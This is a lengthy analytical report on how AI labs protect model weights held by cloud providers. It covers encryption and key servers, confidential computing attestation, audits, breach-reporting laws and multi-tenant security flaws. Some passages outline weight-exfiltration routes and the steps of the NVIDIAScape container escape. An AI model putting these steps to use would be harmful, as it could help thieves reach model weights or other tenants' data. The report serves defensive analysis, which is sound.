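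A limit on the rate of outgoing traffic does not stop an attacker who controls the host machine or the cloud's control plane. Suppose the lab sends all outgoing traffic through a gateway, a virtual machine in its own tenant that measures and slows the traffic. An attacker who controls the hypervisor could copy the weights from memory and send them through the host's own network connection, bypassing the gateway. An attacker in the control plane could copy a disk holding the weights to another tenant and download it from there at full speed. In both cases, the gateway would record no unusual traffic.

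The provider could enforce a limit in its own network equipment, outside the host, which would stop an attacker who controlled only that host. But the lab would then rely on the provider to protect that equipment.

### Encryption with the lab's own keys

A lab can also encrypt its weights before storing them with a provider, so that an intruder who copies the file can't read it. The lab normally uses one key to encrypt the weights and a second key to encrypt the first. The second key stays in a key server, a system that decrypts data for approved callers without revealing the key.

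The protection depends on who controls the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and an AI security company, compares three places for it:

| Location of the key server | Who could misuse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the lab's account | The provider, or an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account | Easy to set up, but requires the most trust |
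| A machine that belongs to the lab, possibly at another site | Anyone who breaks into that machine | The lab has to build a secure key server and connect to it over an outside network |
| The protected area of the machine that runs the model | Anyone who defeats that machine's hardware protection or finds a flaw in its software | Some systems give the protected area no permanent storage for the key |

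Providers often advertise "customer-managed keys" for their own key services. The customer sets the rules for using such a key, but the provider still runs the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. An intruder with the lab's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, then edit the rules to let themselves use it.

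A lab with several providers could keep the encrypted weights at one and the key server at another, so that a thief would have to break into both to steal a readable file from storage. Under the invented figures used earlier, a thief has a 5% chance of breaking into the weakest provider in a given year and a 2% chance of breaking into one of the others. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. In this case, using more than one provider makes the weights harder to steal.

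That advantage disappears when the model runs, because the machine has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls an ordinary host can then read them from memory. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for AI models of this size.

The key server also has to verify which machine is requesting the key. If it accepts access tokens from the provider's identity system, an attacker with a forged token could request the key just as the lab's own program does. Separate keys would then add little protection against an intrusion like Storm-0558.

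Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline for especially dangerous models and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities to use the server. This works better for a restricted model than for a popular one, whose servers may need to load the weights at any time. They also warn that thieves may keep encrypted weights for years, hoping to get the key later, so a lab should treat the theft of an encrypted file as a serious incident.

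### How confidential computing releases the key

Confidential computing deals with both problems. It creates a protected area, technically a trusted execution environment, whose memory the operating system and hypervisor cannot read. It also gives the key server a way to recognise the right program without trusting the provider's login system. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the process works roughly as follows:

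1. The machine measures the software it starts. It computes a fingerprint of each component, and changing even one character of the code would produce a different fingerprint.
2. The lab's program inside the protected area creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
3. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprints and the temporary public key. This signed proof is the attestation.
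4. The program sends the attestation to the lab's key server through the provider's software. The provider's software can pass it on but cannot change it without making the signature invalid.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software the lab has approved.
6. If they match, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program in the protected area can decrypt the reply.
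7. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and loads the model.

A forged Entra ID token would not help an attacker here, because it lacks the hardware's signature. But the attacker could still succeed by logging in to the key server as an administrator and adding a malicious program to the approved list. A lab therefore loses much of the benefit if it lets its administrators log in to the key server through the provider's identity system.

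The attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. A bug could let an outside attacker take over the program and read the weights. The lab also has to know that the finished program matches the source code it inspected. If the provider builds the program, it could add code that leaks the weights, and the fingerprint would match the altered version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each company builds the program from the same source code and checks that the results are identical.

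Old versions of the lab's program are another danger. If the lab replaces the program to fix a flaw but forgets to remove the old fingerprint from the key server's list, an attacker could start the old program, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

Finally, the process depends on the signing key in the hardware, because anyone who obtained it could forge attestations. Confidential computing therefore still has the kind of weakness that Storm-0558 exploited, although this key should be much harder to reach. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each protect the keys for their own chips and vouch for those chips, so the lab gains a guarantor other than the cloud provider. With AWS's Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both runs the machine and vouches for it.

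### Two designs for AI chips

Confidential computing began on general-purpose processors, but a large model runs mainly on AI chips. Its weights must therefore be protected both as they move from the processor to the AI chip and while they are in that chip's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for this.

In the design with native support, the AI chip has its own protected area. It can produce attestations, decrypt data and turn off debugging features that could expose its memory. In one version, only the chip can obtain the key, and the main processor passes along encrypted weights that it cannot read. In the other, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own protected area and re-encrypts them for the chip. The lab has to trust fewer components in the first version. NVIDIA's H100 is the paper's example of a chip with native support.

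The bridging design is for chips that lack these features or systems that do not use them. It treats the AI chip as an extension of the main processor's protected area. Either the hardware allows only that area to communicate with the chip, or the protected area includes the entire virtual machine and everything attached to it. The second option is simpler, but it brings the operating system and other programs inside the boundary, where a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

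Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the bridging design is "not airtight", because the weights travel unencrypted between the processor and the AI chip. Someone who could attach equipment to that connection might be able to read them, even if an administrator using only software might not.

The paper does not cover the connections among AI chips. The common version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model in the earlier example would need at least 25 of them, not counting memory for users' data. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and an attacker might also intercept weights as the system distributes them. The paper also leaves out training, when the weights exist for months on many machines and researchers regularly work with them.

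### Which chips support it, and at what cost

NVIDIA has the most developed support for confidential computing. The H100 was its first AI chip with the feature, and Azure and Google Cloud introduced confidential virtual machines that use it. The first versions had one H100 each, which is too little for the largest models. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for the links between chips. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend the protection to a whole rack of processors and AI chips, which is much closer to what a lab needs for a large model.

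Amazon's Trainium chips rely on the Nitro System to keep operators out. This resembles the bridging design, with a whole virtual machine as the protected area. AWS has also introduced attestation for entire EC2 virtual machines, including those with AI chips. A lab could therefore have its key server check a machine's attestation before releasing a key, although Amazon would still be vouching for its own machine.

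Google's Private AI Compute service, announced in November 2025, processes data from people's devices using Gemini models that run on Google's TPUs in a protected environment. This shows that confidential computing on TPUs is practical for Google's own products. It is not publicly clear whether the TPUs Anthropic rents offer the same protection.

Confidential computing seems to slow language models only modestly, at least on a single GPU. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024) tested it on NVIDIA's H100 and H200 and found that it reduced performance by less than 7% for most typical requests, and by close to zero for larger models and longer requests. Nearly all the extra time came from encrypting data as it moved between the CPU and the GPU, while the calculations themselves ran at about normal speed. A larger model spends more time calculating for each piece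 of data it receives, so encryption takes up a smaller share of the total time.

These measurements do not show how much the protection would slow a frontier model running on dozens of chips, where encrypted links between the chips could add delays. They also do not cover training, in which chips exchange far more data. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, claims that Blackwell runs at nearly the same speed with the protection on. Engineering work may be a greater obstacle than speed, since a lab would have to adapt its software, key-management servers and debugging methods to machines whose memory its own engineers cannot inspect.

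### Attackers who can open the server

Confidential computing is much weaker against people with physical access to the server, which is a serious limitation when a lab wants protection from the owner of the building. Research groups published several physical attacks in 2025. In one, *TEE.fail*, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Although the memory was encrypted, they recovered secrets, including keys that sign attestations for recent Intel processors.

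The immediate danger is the stolen signing key. An attacker could use it to make an unprotected machine look protected, and the lab's key server might then send that machine the key to the weights. The attack also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, because the AI chip's protection depends partly on the processor beside it. It does not offer a cheap way to read weights directly from an AI chip, because the memory of a chip such as the H100 sits in the same package as its computing cores, where it is much harder to tap than an ordinary memory module.

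An outsider could try this on a server they had bought. A lab can defend against that by releasing keys only to specific machines that it knows are in the provider's data centre. This defence fails against the provider's own technicians, or a team of the kind Habryka described, because they could tamper with one of those machines.

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks on the connection between processor and memory from the guarantees of these products. They can reasonably argue that data-centre guards should prevent such attacks, but in a building that a lab rents, the guards work for the provider. RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5, the two highest security levels, require a protected area that resists physical attacks, which the chips on sale do not guarantee. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical access among the risks that remain in their design, along with undiscovered hardware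 flaws and tampering with components before they reach the data centre.

Confidential computing is still useful against an administrator who works remotely, an intruder in the hypervisor or a thief with a forged token. These attackers would need help from someone inside the building, which makes the theft slower, riskier and harder to repeat on many machines. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, similarly aims to make an attack by the machine's operator economically or logically unviable rather than impossible.

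### Whether the labs use it

Neither lab appears to have said publicly that it uses confidential computing to protect the weights of its frontier models in general. *Confidential Inference Systems* describes principles and a reference design, not a system that Anthropic operates. The ten controls listed in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report do not include confidential computing, although the list covers only "notable" controls and Anthropic withholds some details for security reasons.

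OpenAI's statements are also general. *Security on the path to AGI* mentions "cryptographic protections" among OpenAI's defences, and a job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a Trusted Computing and Cryptography team that works on encryption at scale and secure key management. The advertisement shows that OpenAI is investing in this work but not which models it protects. Amazon's claim that its staff cannot reach the chips running GPT-5.6 on Bedrock is more specific, but it comes from the provider and covers one service.

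*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that both labs are probably building confidential systems and that Apple, Google and Meta already run them. Those companies mainly advertise the privacy of users' data. Some of the same technology can protect model weights, but a system built to keep a user's messages private does not necessarily keep the weights secret from the machine's owner.

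### OpenAI's six proposals of May 2024

OpenAI explained what it wanted from the industry in OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024). It noted that companies can keep some valuable secrets offline, such as the keys to a store of cryptocurrency, but that model weights are useful only on machines that people can reach. It proposed six measures to protect them:

| Proposal | What OpenAI wanted | Public evidence since then |
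|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI chips | Weights that only authorised chips can decrypt | Chip makers sell much of the technology; OpenAI has not announced general use for its frontier models |
| Isolation of networks and tenants | Systems that can work offline, and protection from other tenants and the provider | OpenAI described private links and blocked traffic in 2024, and tightened its test environments in 2026 |
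| Better data-centre security | Strict physical controls, and remote switches that isolate a site or wipe its data | OpenAI's hardware chief later called for kill switches in AI clusters |
| Audits designed for AI | Security standards that address the particular risks of AI systems | Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard for SL5 in 2026 |
| AI for cyber defence | Models that help defenders analyse large amounts of security data | OpenAI already did this in 2024 and has since released a specialised cyber model |
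| Resilience and research | Overlapping controls and continual attempts to break them | OpenAI has hired outside testers, but little evidence shows how its controls work together |

The proposal on trusted computing is the most ambitious of the six. OpenAI wanted to encrypt weights for a particular chip or group of chips, so that stolen weights could not run anywhere else. It warned that the technology was immature and that AI chips would probably have security flaws, as ordinary processors had. Chip makers have since made considerable progress, but the attacks of 2025 confirmed the warning.

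OpenAI wrote that weights "must not be accessible by unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians", or by attackers who recruit them or misuse their accounts. It has not publicly shown that it meets this aim. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also showed that OpenAI's networks were less isolated than it wanted.

Progress on data centres is harder to find. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's hardware chief asked for real-time kill switches, monitoring for abnormal behaviour and secure execution in processors and AI chips. He presented these as things the industry should build, which suggests OpenAI did not yet have all of them.

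### Anthropic's security goals

Anthropic publishes goals with dates, so outsiders can compare its plans with the results it reports. In February 2026 it promised to start one to three ambitious security projects by April. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the candidates. One was a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. Another was a trial in which employees would work with models only through a controlled interface, without access to the raw weights.

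Anthropic chose two other projects: a small-scale imitation of a highly secure research environment, and a method of proving that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The second could reveal that an attacker had replaced or altered a model, but it would not detect a thief who only copied the weights, because the model's answers would stay the same.

The secure environment is more relevant to the threat of a dishonest provider. Anthropic planned to test isolated networks, tightly limited remote connections and matching physical security. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to focus on broader improvements. It also said it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

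By 19 October Anthropic was more optimistic, reporting in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built prototypes, measured how much they slowed its work, listed the necessary controls and begun introducing them. It also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". However, it had done little on physical security, which would matter most against a provider's technicians.

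Anthropic's largest remaining security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027, which it expects will make its internal systems much harder to break into. Outsiders cannot judge how much this would reduce Anthropic's dependence on its providers, because the public roadmap omits some details for security reasons and Anthropic could meet the goal without completing the most difficult items.

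The date is also late by Anthropic's own forecast. The company thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for such AI. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the large security upgrade due in July is not among those it names.

In October 2026 Anthropic also added goals for data-centre physical security and platform security. It said these matter more as it builds its own data centres and uses more bare-metal machines, which it can run without a provider's hypervisor.

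## What a lab can check, and who must report a breach

A lab can test the controls it builds itself, but few of those it inherits from its cloud provider. Providers hire outside auditors and share the results with customers, but do not normally let customers inspect their data centres or question their engineers. A lab can also read logs of activity in its own accounts. Its contract determines what the provider owes it after a failure.

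### What auditors examine

The most detailed report that customers commonly receive is the SOC 2. An independent accounting firm writes it, but the provider chooses and pays the firm. The provider's managers describe their system and list its controls, such as a quarterly review of who has administrator access. The accountants judge these controls against criteria set by the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants. For a Type 1 report, they consider only whether the controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and list any exceptions.

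They usually test a sample. If a control failed in a fraction f of cases and the accountants pick n cases at random, the chance that they find no failure is roughly

P = (1 − f)^n

Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider wrongly approved 1% of access requests and the accountants examined 25 requests. They would have a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong. A single weak point is even easier to miss. If they checked 25 of 10,000 accounts for two-factor authentication, they would have a 0.25% chance of picking a single forgotten test account like the one that let Midnight Blizzard into Microsoft, and no chance if the provider had left that account off its list.

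A SOC 2 report also lists controls that the accountants assume the customer has in place. For example, the accountants may conclude that a storage service keeps out unauthorised people provided that the customer deletes the accounts of staff who leave. A lab that doesn't delete them cannot rely on the conclusion. The report may also exclude the provider's own suppliers. If a specialist AI cloud rents its building from another company, the lab may need a separate report on the building's guards and locks.

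ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company identifies its risks, chooses controls and reviews them. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks. Customers usually see the certificate but not the auditors' detailed findings, so they learn less about any one control than from a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

FedRAMP is the US government's approval programme for cloud services that federal agencies use. Assessors test a service against a long list of government requirements and may try to break in. The provider must then keep reporting on its vulnerabilities. FedRAMP is generally the most demanding of the three, but an approval covers only particular services, and a new cluster of AI chips may not be covered.

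All three are useful evidence that a provider does ordinary security work, but none is designed to show whether a leading state hacking group, or a team with an executive's backing, could take a lab's model weights.

### Logs and contract terms

The large providers record the commands issued in a customer's account, such as creating a machine or changing a permission, and who issued them. They generally don't record who read a particular file in bulk storage unless the customer turns on separate logging. A lab that turned it on only after a theft could not recover the missing entries, just as the Commerce Department could not in 2023.

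Customers see much less of what the provider's own staff do. Google Cloud sells Access Transparency, which logs when and why its employees access a customer's content. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer approve or refuse some access requests from support engineers. Both help against an employee who works through the normal tools, but an intruder in the hypervisor would not need those tools. Customers also do not normally receive the identity system's full record of issued tokens, the record that exposed Storm-0558's forgeries.

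Under their standard terms, providers typically promise to notify a customer of a security incident "without undue delay", but set no deadline in hours. Some put this promise in a data-protection addendum written mainly for personal data, so a lawyer might dispute whether it covers model weights. Providers also generally offer audit reports instead of a right to inspect the premises.

Standard terms commonly limit a provider's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If OpenAI spends its $38 billion AWS contract evenly over seven years, it could recover at most about $5.4 billion under such a limit, and much less if only the fees for the service that failed counted. Providers also usually exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, which would probably make up most of the damage from a stolen model.

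OpenAI and Anthropic may have negotiated better terms, but they have published few of them. Anthropic says that companies hosting its data or infrastructure must accept additional security terms, including a documented security programme, independent audits and recognised certifications. The large clouds already offer these to ordinary customers. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's contracts also set a deadline for reporting a theft or let it send in its own inspectors.

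### A theft from a provider's machines

Suppose a cloud provider discovers on 1 February 2027 that someone has copied a lab's model weights from its machines, and tells the lab on 4 February. The lab is based in California and offers the model in New York and the European Union. As far as anyone knows, the thief has not yet used the model to hurt anybody.

A lab relies on its contract with the cloud provider for the first warning of a breach. California's and New York's AI laws and the EU's code of practice all put the duty to report on the developer, and none requires the provider to tell the developer about a breach it has found.

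The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has the strictest rule for this case. A developer that has signed it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of knowing or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. The code's definition of exfiltration includes access to the weights by "an unauthorised actor", so the lab would have to report even if it could not prove that the thief had taken a complete copy. Because the definition refers to weights in "secure storage", a lawyer might argue that it excludes weights copied from a running machine's memory, but such a theft would probably still count as a serious breach.

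The two state laws are much narrower. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same condition. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

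| Source of the duty | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Does it apply if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud contract | Provider | Lab | Usually "without undue delay" | Yes, if the contract covers weights |
| EU code | Lab | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 9 February (five days) | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Lab | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
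| California's SB 53 | Lab | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |

So in this example, the lab would have to report the theft to the EU but not to the state where it is based. Both state laws have a second category, harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include more than $1 billion of damage to property. The theft alone would not qualify, however much it reduced the lab's value. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage. New York's law has the same exclusion.

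Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, however, the laws count a theft as a critical safety incident only after it has injured someone. They would therefore not require a lab to warn the police if it expected the thief to attempt a biological attack, though the lab could still choose to.

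If the thief injured someone with the model in November, the theft would become reportable. The New York deadline would start when the lab determined that this had happened, or learned enough to reasonably believe it had. But the lab would have no logs from a stolen copy and might never connect the injury to its model.

### How long the authorities might wait

The legal deadlines run from the lab's knowledge, not from the theft or the provider's discovery. The total delay is

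T = d + n + r

where d is the time the provider takes to detect the theft, n the time it takes to notify the lab, and r the time the lab takes to report. Only r has a fixed limit under the EU code. If a provider took 60 days to detect a theft and tell the lab, roughly as long as the Department of Veterans Affairs may have waited for Microsoft's warning, the AI Office might first hear of it on day 65, and the lab would have met its deadline.

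The lab would also need the provider's help to write the report. The European Commission asks for the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events and the response, to the best of the developer's knowledge, and the provider would hold much of this information. The provider's first explanation could also be wrong, as Microsoft's was for months after Storm-0558. The code deals with this by requiring updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York let developers amend their reports but do not require them to.

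Another lab using the same provider might learn nothing from these reports. Both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries, California's from 2027 and New York's from 2028. The Cyber Safety Review Board advised providers to disclose their own flaws, but its advice is not binding.

### Whether the rules reach the host

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A company that only runs somebody else's model does not meet this definition. Google trains frontier models, but it has to report only incidents involving "its" models, which would not naturally include Claude on Google Cloud.

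Neither state's law clearly settles whether a host that retrains a lab's model becomes the developer of the new version. Both laws count the computing used for the original training together with that used for any later modifications, so Microsoft, which has a licence to OpenAI's models, might become the developer of a version it had modified.

The penalty clause in New York's law also refers to "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This could be read to include a cloud provider, but only large developers have to file. Under the New York State Senate text, a developer can argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so a lab could blame its host. This would help the lab's defense but would not make the host liable for a reporting failure. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each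 later one, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the EU code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all signed it, but the three cloud companies' commitments concern the models they develop themselves. Under the code, a developer must give outsiders a way to report incidents to the developer or to the authorities. A cloud host could use that channel, but the code does not require it to.

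Other laws do require cloud providers to report incidents. The EU's NIS2 directive requires them to give national authorities an initial warning of significant incidents within 24 hours, and in some cases to notify customers. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if it matters to the company's investors, and Amazon might reasonably conclude that the theft of one customer's file does not.

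### Duties to prevent a theft

The EU code makes the developer responsible for security in buildings it may not own. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, describes a commitment to protect models and their "physical infrastructure" throughout the models' lives. The developer must also specify which attackers it aims to stop.

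The detailed measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption in storage and transit, with decryption only into temporary memory
- confidential computing "as appropriate"
- restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices
- background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to the weights

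A lab that rents its machines can do some of this only through its contracts. For example, Anthropic cannot enter the accounts in which Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock, so it would need Amazon to tell it where the copies are. The code also calls for independent security reviews "as appropriate", but only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, so a lab that trusts its own team could argue that it needs no outside review.

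SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from people inside and outside the company. The law does not define "unreleased", which could cover any weights the public cannot download, or only those of models not yet on sale. Under the second reading, a developer would not have to describe how it protects the copies on Bedrock or Azure. The EU code is clearer, because its security measures apply until the weights are available for public download or the developer has securely deleted them.

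California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives the state a way to act on a complaint like Habryka's. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A regulator would therefore probably start with the compliance framework.

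In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed closing part of the gap in state law by requiring US developers to report any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone is hurt. The duty to report would still fall on the developer. Developers' security programmes would also have to cover the infrastructure for training and running models, and the access they give to trusted partners. A separate provision would require good security from third parties that could misuse their privileged access to a model, such as access to a version without its safeguards. A cloud host might fit that description, but Anthropic does not say whether it would.

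### The Commission and the White House accord

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could ask a developer to explain its security practices, including how it checks its cloud providers. The developer may need a provider's permission to answer fully, and the public might never see the reply.

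President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), a report by NDTV Profit, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. An auditor working for OpenAI or Anthropic could ask how the lab supervises its cloud providers, but would need Amazon's or Microsoft's agreement to examine their data centres. Google signed, but it is unclear whether its auditor would examine how Google Cloud protects other companies' models or only Google's own AI development.

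## Whether the labs would be safer without the large clouds

A lab that owned its data centres could send inspectors into them without asking Amazon or Microsoft. It would no longer have to worry about a provider's executives or share an identity system with millions of other users. But it would have to do the security work that the large providers now do, or pay a smaller company to do it.

Neither lab could leave the large clouds soon, so their realistic choice is where to put new capacity. Anthropic, for example, uses more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and has agreed to take up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity.

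### What a large provider adds

A large provider spreads the cost of security over a huge number of customers. Microsoft could assign the equivalent of about 35,000 engineers to its security programme, which no AI lab could match. Amazon could afford to design the Nitro hardware because it uses it in all its new servers. The large clouds already have guarded buildings around the world, though RAND accepts a standard provider's data centre only up to SL2.

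Providers can also use what they learn from attacks on one customer to protect others. AWS claims in *Building AI defenses at scale* that it analyses more than 400 trillion network flows a day, and that in 2025 it blocked over 300 million attempts to maliciously encrypt customers' files in S3. These figures indicate the scale of AWS's monitoring but not how many attacks it misses. For example, the count of encryption attempts would not include a thief who used a valid token to read a file of model weights.

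OpenAI has also benefited from the large providers' tracking of state hacking groups. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had identified five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among the users of OpenAI's services, and OpenAI closed their accounts. The groups had used its models for tasks such as translation and finding errors in code, and there was no sign that they had tried to steal model weights. OpenAI would probably have found it harder to recognise them without Microsoft's records of their earlier attacks. But knowing a group did not always enable Microsoft to keep it out. Less than a month before the announcement, Microsoft had disclosed that Midnight Blizzard, a group it knew well, had been reading its executives' email.

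A lab that left the large clouds would still have some of this intelligence, because providers publish part of it. In November 2026 Google's threat researchers revealed that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting an unknown flaw in VMware vCenter, which companies use to manage their own virtual machines. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), the attacks began by early September, more than two months before a fix was available. A lab that ran its own data centre with vCenter would have been exposed during those months, even if it had full access to Google's reports.

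### A larger target with more people inside

A flaw in a large cloud is worth more to an attacker than a flaw in one lab's private system. An intelligence agency that would not spend $50 million to break into a single lab might spend it on a method that also worked on ten ministries and a hundred companies. The Entra ID flaw that Mollema found in 2025 would have given an attacker access to many organisations.

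Leaving the large clouds would help a lab less against the most determined attackers. The draft SL5 standard assumes that a state might spend up to $1 billion on one top-priority operation, so a lab with valuable enough model weights could attract such an attack wherever it kept them. The lab would mainly avoid being affected by attacks on other cloud customers.

A lab that ran its own data centre could reduce the number of people with access to its servers. It would still need guards, technicians and administrators, but it could decide whom to hire, how to vet them and which of them could approach the servers. With a smaller staff, however, it might have to let the same people both run a system and check it for misuse.

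### Specialist AI clouds

Both labs already rent from CoreWeave, the best-known specialist AI cloud. OpenAI signed an $11.9 billion contract with it in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Coreweave signs multi-year cloud deal with Anthropic to power Claude*. In April 2026, CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement to support the "development and deployment" of Claude (CoreWeave, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's chief executive called it a multibillion-dollar contract for NVIDIA chips in US data centres. The word "development" suggests that Anthropic may keep unreleased models on CoreWeave's servers.

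Specialist AI clouds, also called "neoclouds", have grown quickly, and some have poor security. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis concludes that most do. Hedgehog, which sells networking software to such providers, describes one SemiAnalysis test. The testers could see information about other tenants, some software was two years out of date, and the program that controlled each machine in the cluster had a public internet address. The testers eventually produced a working attack that ran their own code in another tenant's area.

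vCluster, whose software the provider was using, blames the provider for putting several customers on the same machines. It recalls that SemiAnalysis made the same criticism of CoreWeave Classic, an older CoreWeave service, in March 2025. Hedgehog and vCluster both sell products that separate tenants, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably rent whole machines or clusters from these companies, which would protect them from attacks by other tenants on the same server. The findings are more worrying as evidence of how careful a provider is. A provider that leaves software unpatched for two years on its shared machines may also neglect the control plane that manages a lab's private ones.

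### One flaw in many clouds

Moving to another provider does not remove the software that all of them use. In July 2025 Wiz published a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to NVIDIA's AI chips. A container packages a program with the files it needs. Unlike a virtual machine, it shares the core of its operating system with the other containers on the machine. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how an attacker could get out of one:

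1. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program outside it, with full control of the host machine, to set up access to the chip.
2. The helper inherits settings from the container, which the attacker has written.
3. One of these settings makes a program load an extra piece of code before it runs.
4. The attacker puts malicious code in the container and points the setting at it. The helper loads the code and runs it with full control of the host.

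A flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit let an attacker escape a container by putting only three lines in the file that describes it. On a machine shared by several customers, the attacker could then have stolen other customers' models. *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (Çıtak, 2025) gives Wiz's estimate that about 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable, including some at the major providers.

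Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May at a hacking contest in Berlin and won $30,000 for it, according to SecurityWeek. NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later, when a patch was available. A year after that, SemiAnalysis used the same flaw to break out of a container at a working provider. Hedgehog notes that the testers gained control of a virtual machine, so the hypervisor still separated them from the physical server.

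How much harm such a flaw does depends on what else the provider has built. Two Wiz researchers used one flaw in the same toolkit, probably an earlier one from 2024, against more than ten cloud providers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, presented three of the results:

| Service | What the researchers reached |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Container Instances | No other tenant's data |
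| Replicate, which runs AI models for developers | Limited data, and Replicate actively detected intrusions |
| Paperspace, the AI cloud of DigitalOcean | All tenants' models, secrets and source code |

The same flaw did no harm to other tenants at Azure but exposed everything at Paperspace, which is some of the best evidence for staying with a large provider. The speakers picked the three services as examples, so the comparison cannot establish a general rule, but it fits Wiz's view that containers are not a strong barrier and its advice to use at least one stronger one, such as a virtual machine.

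A lab's own data centre would have the same problem. In spring 2026 attackers exploited Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of Linux that affected all the major versions released since 2017. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports that the attack used a 732-byte program, worked every time, left no traces on disk and let an attacker escape from any container in a Kubernetes cluster. OpenAI managed its research clusters with Kubernetes in 2024, and would presumably want similar software in its own data centre.

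### Oracle and the labs' planned data centres

Most of the data centres that the labs have announced as their own also depend on other companies. OpenAI launched Stargate, its largest building programme, in January 2025 with Oracle and the investors SoftBank and MGX. The developer Crusoe built the data centre at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses it through Oracle's cloud, so OpenAI has added another cloud provider there.

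Oracle's public record is mixed. The Cyber Safety Review Board described Oracle's practice of giving each customer a separate signing key as one of the better designs. In 2025, a hacker took user names from two old Oracle servers. Oracle told customers the servers had never been part of its current cloud. As at Microsoft, the weak point was old equipment, although no one has linked this theft to an AI lab. Oracle has since moved from quarterly to monthly security updates for its software, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

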